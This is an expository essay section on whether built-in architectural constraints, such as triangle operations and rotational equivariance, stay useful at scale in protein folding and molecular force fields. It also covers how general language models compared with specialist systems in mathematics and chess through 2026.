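Apple trained the largest SimpleFold model on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted the rest, and Apple kept mainly predictions with high confidence scores. It finished training on a smaller, higher-quality set that also combined experimental structures with predictions.

SimpleFold is hard to treat as a success for learning without built-in structure, because it learned from millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions. AlphaFold 2 had used its constraints to learn from a limited number of experiments, so Apple in effect moved much of the built-in structure from the architecture into the training data. SimpleFold shows that a plain transformer can represent at least a good part of what AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold learned about proteins, but not that such a network could have learned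 it from experiments alone.

Apple trained a 700-million-parameter version on experimental structures alone, and accuracy tended to improve as it added predicted structures. But it didn't train a network with triangle operations on the same data. That comparison would show how much those operations help when data are scarce.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) also describe replacing built-in constraints with data in *SeedFold*. They note that AlphaFold 3's structure module lacks the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2's and may therefore generalise badly from a small dataset. To address this, they trained SeedFold on 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as in the experimental set, with AlphaFold 2 supplying almost all of the additional ones. When they removed the predicted structures partway through training, SeedFold immediately got worse at predicting single proteins.

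### Removing one part at a time

A cleaner experiment changes the architecture and leaves everything else alone. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, started from Boltz-1, an open system modelled on AlphaFold 3. They compared three versions of its main network:

- the original, with both triangle operations
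- Pairmixer, which keeps triangle multiplication but drops triangle attention and the updates to individual amino acids
- an ordinary transformer that updates individual amino acids but not the table of pairs.

All three versions still used alignments and the same diffusion module. The researchers trained each version at three sizes and tested it on 533 structures that did not closely resemble the training data. They measured accuracy with LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby atoms match the true ones.

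At the largest size, Pairmixer reached the original's score of 0.78 in 66% of the training time, and it matched or beat the original at the smaller sizes. The ordinary transformer did worse than Pairmixer at every size given the same training time, even though the researchers had tuned it as well as they could.

These results suggest that AlphaFold 3 has more built-in structure than it needs, but that triangle multiplication is worth the computation it requires. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 worked well with either triangle operation alone and best with both. In Pairmixer's tests, using both no longer had an advantage. Three model sizes are too few to show whether a plain transformer would catch up at larger sizes.

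SimpleFold seems to suggest the opposite, but it uses a pretrained language model and, in its best version, many more parameters. A plain transformer may need these to make up for the missing triangle layers. Whether a model needs triangle layers may also depend on the task. *Proteína* (Geffner, Didi and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that designs new protein backbones instead of predicting existing ones. The transformer performed very well without triangle layers, which were optional, and leaving them out made it practical to design backbones of up to 800 amino acids. The researchers trained it on up to 21 million predicted structures.

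### Making the built-in structure larger

SeedFold's developers scaled up AlphaFold 3's design and kept its triangle operations. They tried doubling the layers in the main network, doubling the layers in the structure module, and lengthening the list of numbers in each cell of the table of pairs. Longer lists helped most: going from 128 numbers to 256 gave the largest gain, and 512 gave a smaller one. The final system had 923 million parameters, up from 432 million in the starting design.

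They also made a version with a form of triangle attention that needs less computation. In the usual form, computation grows with the cube of the number of amino acids, so a protein twice as long takes eight times as much. In the new form, it grows with the square. The table compares both versions with AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench, a set of structures with low similarity to the training data. The figure for single proteins is LDDT, and the others are success rates for predicting how two molecules fit together.

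| Task | AlphaFold 3 | SeedFold | SeedFold, cheaper attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Protein and protein | 72.9% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| Antibody and its target | 47.9% | 53.2% | 46.9% |
| Protein and small molecule | 64.9% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Protein and RNA | 62.3% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Protein and DNA | 79.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% |

Between them, the two versions beat AlphaFold 3 on everything in the table except DNA, though neither led throughout. Scale and built-in structure worked well together here, although Sutton expected them to compete in practice. Triangle operations are also general enough to benefit from more compute, unlike a hand-written rule about one type of protein.

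### Leading systems in 2026

Most of the leading systems with published designs still use triangle operations. In July 2026, Hua, Ma and colleagues released OpenDDE (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*), which has 655 million parameters and took about 414,000 GPU-hours to train. It keeps AlphaFold 3's 48 blocks of pair processing, with 384 numbers per cell, and adds further triangle updates for parts of amino acids such as side chains. They compared several systems and found that accuracy on antibodies rose with training compute, with diminishing gains. The systems differ in data and design, so this trend is looser than a scaling law for a single architecture.

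OpenDDE's developers consider IsoDDE, a closed system, the most capable, and say their own is similarly accurate. Too little is public about IsoDDE to show which parts of its design matter.

Engineers are still working to reduce the computation that triangle operations require. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) replaces triangle attention with an approximation, much as SeedFold does. In *TurboPairFormer* (2026), Ran, Lowman and colleagues call triangle attention a core computation in systems like AlphaFold 3 and present faster code for training it. A system from November, described in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026), uses both AlphaFold-style triangle operations. Developers would have little reason to do this work if a plain transformer were as good.

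The alignment looks easier to replace. In May, Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released ESMFold2, which can predict structures without an alignment. It relies on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, is subtitled "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins".

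That describes part of the design well, since a large, general model now does work that AlphaFold 2 did with specially prepared data. But ESMFold2 still turns the language model's output into a table of pairs and refines it through 48 layers, as Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* explains. Alignments can still be useful. In one comparison that supplied them, ESMFold2 scored 79% and AlphaFold 3 scored 82%, according to *biological molecules as language*.

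### Tests outside the training data

AlphaFold 2 generalises well to new proteins. DeepMind tested it on 3,144 protein chains published after its training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse than at CASP14 but still very small. A system that could only recall known structures would not have been this accurate.

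It is harder to tell how much AlphaFold 3's accuracy on small molecules, such as drugs, depends on similarity to its training data. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat standard docking programs, which search for the position where a molecule fits a protein, on a benchmark of 428 structures. The version tested was trained on no structures published after September 2019, and the benchmark structures came from 2021 or later. But DeepMind didn't remove test proteins that resembled ones in the training data, so it might have done well partly by reproducing where similar molecules attach to similar proteins. For a related test on molecules chemically bonded to a protein, removing similar proteins would have left only five independent groups of examples, too few for a useful result.

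Škrinjar and colleagues asked in the title of a 2025 paper whether such systems have "moved beyond memorisation". Hua and colleagues cite the paper when they say that improvements in predicting complexes have begun to slow.

A good way to check a model is to change the input in a way that should change its answer. Cereblon, a human protein that some cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when a drug is. Abramson and colleagues gave AlphaFold 3 the protein with and without the drug, and it predicted the closed shape both times. AlphaFold 3 had not learned how the drug affects this protein's shape, though one protein can't show how common the problem is. More broadly, Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that running AlphaFold 3 repeatedly doesn't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

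Wang, Lu and colleagues tested SimpleFold on proteins that change shape when a molecule attaches, generating five structures per protein and checking how well they covered both known shapes. SimpleFold scored 0.893, compared with 0.864 for AlphaFlow, the version of AlphaFold 2 retrained with flow matching. On proteins that switch between two quite different folds, the scores were almost equal, at 0.734 for SimpleFold and 0.730 for AlphaFlow. AlphaFlow was better at predicting which parts of those proteins move.

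In a more recent test, Hua and colleagues collected 164 structures of antibodies attached to their targets, all new enough that earlier systems could not have trained on them. OpenDDE correctly predicted 66.4% of the interfaces, ESMFold2 51.0% and Boltz-1 25.0%. When the researchers generated many predictions per structure and counted a success if any of them was right, OpenDDE's rate approached 90%. For many antibodies, it had therefore generated a correct prediction but not ranked it first.

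Even within molecular biology, a system that predicts one kind of interaction well may not predict another well. In preliminary tests, Hua and colleagues found little correlation between how well systems predict contacts between proteins and how well they place small molecules. They don't claim that OpenDDE is a good tool for screening drugs, and they expect it to need separate data and further training in chemistry to become one.

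## Whether built-in symmetry loses its value at scale

AlphaFold 3 showed that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but it did not show how much the symmetry helps. Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* implies that the benefit should shrink as compute grows. Researchers have tested this by training networks with and without such symmetry at a range of scales.

### Three possible patterns

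A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so what happens to a constrained system's early lead depends on how steep its line is compared with the unconstrained system's. If its line is flatter, the lead shrinks and eventually reverses. If the lines are parallel, the lead stays a constant factor. If its line is steeper, the lead grows, and the constraint is more valuable at large scale than at small scale.

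Suppose that a constrained system's error is 2C^(−0.10) and an unconstrained system's error is 4C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute.

| Compute | Constrained system's error | Unconstrained system's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The errors are equal when C^0.05 = 2, which gives C = 2^20, or about a million units. A researcher limited to a thousand units would find the constrained system clearly ahead and would see signs of a reversal only in the slopes.

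The crossing point depends heavily on those slopes. If the unconstrained system's exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the lines would cross at 2^25, or 34 million units. At 0.11 they would cross at 2^100. Measured exponents are often uncertain by a few hundredths. Experiments can therefore show how a lead changes over the range they cover, but not reliably predict where it would reverse.

### Image recognition

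The best-known reversal happened in image recognition, where convolutional networks had led for most of the 2010s. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut each picture into square patches and gave the patches to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. The model had to learn from data which patches were neighbours.

When trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on Google's private collection of 300 million pictures, they scored higher. In tests on parts of that collection, a small vision transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network with 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more.

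Later work made this look less like a general effect of scale. In 2021 Touvron and colleagues trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone, largely by distorting and mixing the training pictures more heavily, so the amount of data needed depended on how the models were trained. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy. Convolution's assumptions had therefore not held these networks back, even with more than ten times as many pictures as in the original comparison.

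### What rotational symmetry asks of a network

Convolution builds in a symmetry of shifts. For molecules and solid objects, the disputed symmetry is usually rotation. A network f is equivariant if, for every rotation g and input x,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

so it makes no difference whether the rotation comes before or after the network. If the output doesn't change at all, the network is invariant. A molecule's energy should be invariant, because it is the same whichever way the molecule faces. The forces on its atoms are arrows, and they should turn with it.

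Ordinary networks lack this property. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a small example using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged. Turning the arrow by 180° gives (−1, −1), which ReLU changes to (0, 0), so the output does not turn with the input.

Designers have several remedies. They can turn every input to a standard orientation before the network processes it. They can restrict the layers so that each group of numbers behaves as a plain quantity, an arrow or a more complicated geometric object (a higher-order tensor), and so that the layers combine these only in ways that respect rotation. Or they can leave the network unchanged and rotate the training examples at random, as DeepMind did for AlphaFold 3. This method, data augmentation, teaches the symmetry only approximately.

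Some symmetries are far harder to learn from examples than others. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many altered copies of a molecular structure a network would need, assuming that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms. For rotation, an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² = 201 square ångströms. Dividing this area into squares 0.1 ångströms wide gives about 20,000 copies, which is feasible with a large dataset. Mirror symmetry needs only two copies, while covering every ordering of 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 copies.

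Nearly all current models of this kind therefore build in the fact that neither the order of the atoms nor the position of the whole molecule matters. This includes plain transformers, which ignore the order of their inputs unless designers add position labels. The experiments on scale mostly test adding rotation to the symmetries that both sides already accept.

### Falling and colliding objects

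Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared two transformers on predicting how solid objects move as they fall and collide. Each simulated scene contained 3 to 10 objects with surfaces made of triangles, averaging about 5,500 triangles per scene. Each transformer received the scene at two moments and predicted the position of every corner at the next. One transformer was a standard design, and the other was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. The researchers chose the equivariant one because it otherwise closely resembled the standard one.

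Even the standard transformer had built-in constraints. Half of its attention units could compare triangles only within the same object, and its output moved each object as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity had substantially improved the results in early tests. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one constraint to a system that already has several.

The researchers varied training compute from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations and fitted these formulas for the lowest error at each budget:

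standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard transformer's throughout this range. The standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error.

The uncertainty ranges for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the lead could equally be shrinking, constant or growing. The formulas' point estimates imply that it shrinks slowly, from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest compute budget to 1.8 at the largest, and reverses near 10^27 operations. But the largest budget was only about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 required, which also makes any forecast of a reversal very weak.

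The practical advantage is smaller than a factor of 13. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently because it performs many small operations. Better software might fix this, but at the time the inefficiency could have cancelled most of the advantage.

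They also fixed the compute and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant transformer's lead widened a lot. When training repeated the same examples thousands of times, data augmentation, which rotated and shifted them afresh each time, made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one. When every example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead. Augmentation can therefore make up for scarce data, but in this experiment it didn't remove the equivariant transformer's advantage in compute.

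### Forces between atoms

A growing lead appeared in work on interatomic potentials, which are functions that take the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and return their energy. The force on each atom can be derived from this energy. Chemists use these functions to simulate how molecules and materials behave. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies but are slow, so researchers train networks to imitate them.

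Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. All four update each atom's description using the descriptions of nearby atoms, but they differ in how they handle geometry. The last column of the table gives the predicted effect of a thousandfold increase in compute, calculated from each fitted exponent.

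| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent for compute | Error remaining after 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 37% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 30% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 17% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 6% |

With each tenfold increase in compute, eSEN's lead over the unconstrained network grows by a factor of about 1.8. This contradicts an older finding. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found that a better architecture shifts the scaling line without changing its slope. The ranking of slopes was the same when compute was measured in hours on identical chips, which counts the equivariant networks' slower operations against them.

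Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through data augmentation. They trained it on each structure and five rotated copies of it, with an extra penalty for errors on the copies. This took six times as much compute and left the exponent for compute unchanged. In another test, they repeated 1% of the data 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and stopped following its power law. Augmentation returned its exponent to about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

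How much of this comes from symmetry is less clear than the table suggests. GemNet-OC processes four atoms at a time and the others only two, which may explain much of its advantage over EGNN. Raising the order of eSEN's tensors from 2 to 4 also made its line steeper, but eSEN is equivariant at either setting, so this gain must come from richer descriptions of geometry and not from the symmetry itself. Equivariance may make those descriptions practical, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

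The comparison also leaves out plain transformers, the architecture that has benefited most from scale elsewhere, because they trained unstably on this task. The researchers enlarged each network only until it filled the 40 gigabytes of memory on a single chip. The results are good evidence of a growing lead among networks of this type at university scale, but they provide little evidence about billion-parameter models.

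### Molecular models without built-in symmetry

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got a plain transformer to work on such data. They took the architecture of Llama 2, a language model, removed its position labels and gave it the atoms' coordinates. It had no built-in rotational symmetry and no rule about which atoms count as neighbours, though they rotated the training structures at random. They trained a billion-parameter version on 4 million structures and compared it with a small eSEN network trained on the same data with roughly the same compute. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

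| | eSEN, 6 million parameters | Plain transformer, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 130 | 118 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer was faster than eSEN despite having over 150 times as many parameters, because chips and software suit its operations well. Its energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. Most simulations depend mainly on forces, so Kreiman and colleagues are generous in describing its accuracy as matching eSEN's. The comparison also covers only one compute budget, so it can't show whether the gap in forces would widen or close. The transformer's error fell predictably up to a billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off.

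The transformer learned much of what designers usually build in. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it almost correctly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees). In the transformer's early layers, the influence of one atom on another weakened roughly with the square of the distance, as electric forces do.

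The researchers restored position labels, so the order of the atoms could affect the answer. Shuffling the order then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average. A network that needed to see all 30! orderings could not have learned this, so the estimates by Bigi and colleagues are better read as a ranking of difficulty than as literal requirements.

Bigi and colleagues trained large potentials without built-in rotational symmetry and found them as accurate as leading equivariant ones, and sometimes more accurate. Their networks were also fast, though they often needed more passes through the data because they had to learn the symmetry. Unlike the transformer, the networks still used information only from nearby atoms.

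Some of the speed comes from dropping another law of physics, conservation of energy. Models that predict forces directly, instead of deriving them from the energy, run two to three times as fast, but their simulations can then gain or lose energy. Users can correct many such errors afterwards. For example, rotating the molecule at random before each simulation step keeps small directional errors from building up.

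These results make it hard to argue that large molecular models need built-in rotational symmetry, but they don't contradict the slopes that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured. A well-designed network without that symmetry can match equivariant ones at one scale and still improve more slowly as both grow. Settling the question would require training a well-tuned plain transformer and a well-tuned, scaled-up eSEN on the same data at many compute budgets.

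Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting and reject any general rule for or against built-in equivariance. They cite experiments in which networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew, while data augmentation gave better accuracy on small datasets. This contradicts the usual expectation that structure helps most when data are scarce. Lippmann and Hamprecht also note that equivariant networks can be hard to train and less efficient on standard chips.

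Engineers are still reducing the computation that built-in symmetry requires. *BranchIP* (Zichi, Harari and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivariant potential that learns where it can skip tensor products, the computationally demanding operations that combine geometric information from neighbouring atoms. In tests on two materials, it ran 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast with a limited loss of accuracy. The balance between the two approaches therefore depends partly on software and hardware, which keep changing.

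### Exact symmetries and approximate beliefs

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes a common reply to Sutton. The reply is that symmetries and conservation laws in physics are truths about the world, whereas Sutton's examples of failed human knowledge were rules of thumb.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a molecule's true energy is 10, and an unconstrained network predicts 9 when it faces one way and 12 when it faces another. The squared errors are 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average. The mean of the two predictions is 10.5, which has a squared error of only 0.25. The difference, 2.25, is the variance of the predictions. In general, if all orientations are equally likely,

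average squared error = squared error of the mean prediction + variance across orientations

Averaging a model's predictions over orientations makes them invariant. It can't increase the average squared error, because it reduces that error by the variance of the predictions across orientations, which is never negative. Building in an exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so it doesn't raise the minimum error approached as compute grows. It does require extra computation and make training harder, but it loses its value at scale only if these disadvantages outweigh what it saves.

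A false symmetry does raise the lowest error a model can reach. A program for reading handwritten digits that was exactly invariant to rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9. Designers can also state a true symmetry wrongly. Falling objects obey the same laws in every orientation only if the direction of gravity turns with the scene, so Brehmer and colleagues had to supply that direction as an input. Without it, an equivariant network could not determine which way is down.

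Creed and colleagues report that the reply to Sutton treats locality, the idea that only nearby atoms matter, as a truth of physics. Locality is an approximation, because electric forces weaken only gradually with distance. Designers commonly let each atom interact directly only with atoms within a fixed distance, between 6 and 12 ångströms. Kreiman and colleagues trained a transformer without this limit. In some layers, it gathered most of its information about an atom from within a distance that ranged from 2 to 15 ångströms, depending on how isolated the atom was.

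Whether an approximate belief helps can even depend on how the task is framed. The standard preference for simple solutions suits networks that sort pictures into classes, but it reduced accuracy when Teney and colleagues had a network output a pictured digit as a number from the same pictures. Convolution is another approximate belief, and its value in image recognition varied with the amount of data and the training recipe.

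Designers can write rotational symmetry exactly as a one-line equation, although Sutton counts symmetry among the things too complex for them to write down. Nobody has an equation like that for what counts as an object or what another person wants, so experiments on molecules are weak evidence about whether designers should build those ideas in.

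## Whether broadly trained models overtake specialist systems

Experiments on symmetry compare networks designed for the same job. Advocates of scale also make the bolder prediction that a model trained on very varied data will carry skills from one field into another, as Amodei believes GPT-2 began to do. They expect such a model to eventually beat systems designed for one field alone. Mathematics and chess are good tests of this because specialist systems led in both and success is easy to recognise.

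### AlphaProof and formal proof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean proof consists largely of commands called tactics, and after each one Lean displays what is left to prove. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers, *m* and *n*, is even. One tactic writes *m* as 2*a* and *n* as 2*b*, which leaves us to prove that 2*a* + 2*b* is even. A second tactic gives *a* + *b* as the number to double. Lean checks the algebra, and no goals remain. If a tactic is invalid, Lean returns an error.

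Proof then becomes a game for one player, in which the remaining goals are the position and each tactic is a move. AlphaProof's network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, while a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores the promising tactics. Tactics are lines of text, so the network can't list them all and proposes a sample, as AlphaTensor's does. A tactic can also split one goal into several, and the search then has to prove them all.

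Problems were harder to supply, because people had written relatively few in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems in all. Translation errors did limited harm, because AlphaProof could often still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trained on many variants of a single problem, such as simpler cases, before returning to the original.

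At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

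AlphaProof was therefore a specialist prover that already depended on a broad model, since Gemini supplied most of its practice material.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 points on that year's Olympiad, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, with no internet access, code or proof checker. Three former medallists graded the proofs. Google DeepMind also scored 35 with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers.

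Both companies presented these as general models, but both had given mathematics special attention. OpenAI calls its system a "general-purpose reasoning model" and said it had no Olympiad-specific training. Yet Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had set out months earlier to use such problems to train a model to think for hours. Google DeepMind gave Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems.

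Specialists were still keeping up at this point. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several Lean systems that did as well or better on contests. Aristotle, which combines a fine-tuned prover with tree search and informal reasoning, also reached gold level at the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. But Numina-Lean-Agent is barely a specialist, because its developers built it by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, to Lean and some search tools. By the end of 2025, a general model with the right tools could match the best dedicated provers on contest problems.

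### From contests to open problems

Research problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance, or whether a proof exists. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) stated that the model was general-purpose, with no training specific to mathematics and no added program for searching through proof strategies. The model's construction used algebraic number theory, which geometers had not expected to help. A broadly trained model ought to be good at making such connections, though a system trained only on the whole of mathematics might have made this one too.

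Other results came from models that people also use for ordinary work. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, released to the public only weeks before, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in more than two dimensions. The conjecture concerned when a function made of polynomials can be reversed. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that the counterexample was short enough for a social media post. In August, an early version of Astra, OpenAI's next main model, produced ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000.

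The most famous results came between September and December.

| Result | Model | How it worked | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents at once, able to run code and read a saved copy of the web | GPT-6 Astra wrote it afterwards, in 17 hours |
| 372 groups of results, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly one agent and one prompt per problem | For many results, but not all |
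| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unreleased version of Claude | Alpöge chose the approach and worked with the model | 17 million lines |
| Invariant subspace problem, December | Unreleased version of Claude | Worked in Anthropic's assistant for Slack, a workplace messaging service | 3,640 lines |

OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can predict a speed that grows without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that staff steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that such a breakdown was possible and others to prove that it wasn't. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems, then used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The solution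 took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. The search was very large, but it had little in common with AlphaZero's tree search, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and people made some of the decisions about where to look next.

Willison estimated that the whole effort, including the problems the agents didn't solve, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the work on Navier–Stokes comes to about $6.5 million. Two mathematicians who used OpenAI's products, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, were working on the same family of problems. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use contributed to its models' training.

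October's release is better evidence of what a model can do without steering. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, used the same procedure for most of them, and used an average of the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. If each group of results answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that three of the 722 manuscripts were soon withdrawn and that none of those three had a Lean proof.

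One of the October results allows a direct comparison with a more specialised method. Earlier in 2026, researchers using AlphaEvolve had lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication by less than 0.0002, to about 2.371. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large. The new method has no practical use yet, because the exponent describes only extremely large matrices. AlphaTensor's methods are for small matrices, so this result doesn't replace them.

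The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In a note that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and directed Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished Alpöge, who admits he hasn't mastered all the mathematics involved. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs checked the Lean proof within a day, and that two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Five days later, Anthropic researchers and an AI agent released a version with about 76,000 lines.

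Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem grew out of OpenAI's work. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of the space in place, and the answer is no. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), Claude read an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker version of the problem on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. Two days after Anthropic published the proof, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether certain four-dimensional shapes are all versions of the ordinary sphere. OpenAI's Lean proof follows a different route from the accompanying papers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

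AlphaProof uses Lean at every move of its search, whereas the newer models mostly look for an argument in ordinary language, test parts of it with code, and produce the formal version later. Anthropic reports that for an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The person giving the instructions was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. General models have also taken over translating mathematics into Lean. Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*).

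In mathematics, general models have overtaken the specialist provers, but the checker is still a specialist tool that people designed around exact rules of logic. It is less clear how much of the general models' success comes from their broad training. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much mathematics their unreleased models were trained on. AlphaProof also didn't have comparable resources, since its network had only about 3 billion parameters. A fair test would give a model trained only on mathematics the same compute as a general one. Without that test, the results show that a broadly trained model can be extraordinarily skilled in one field, but not that its breadth produced the skill.

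### Language models at chess

Broad training has helped much less in chess. In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google company that runs machine-learning contests, held a knockout tournament for eight general language models, which had to choose their moves without a chess engine. A model that failed to give a legal move after several attempts lost the game, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 went out in the first round after repeatedly failing to find legal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, who commentated on the final, guessed that o3 was playing at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800.

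A rating of 1200 is typical of a casual player, whereas Stockfish 14 was rated 3555 in 2021. These ratings come from different scales, so they can't be compared exactly. If they were on the same scale, o3 would score about one point in 800,000 games against Stockfish, and no plausible correction would close the gap. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ratings for language models, and Google reported a large improvement over its previous generation. All these models are older than the ones that proved the theorems of autumn 2026, so the current gap may be smaller.

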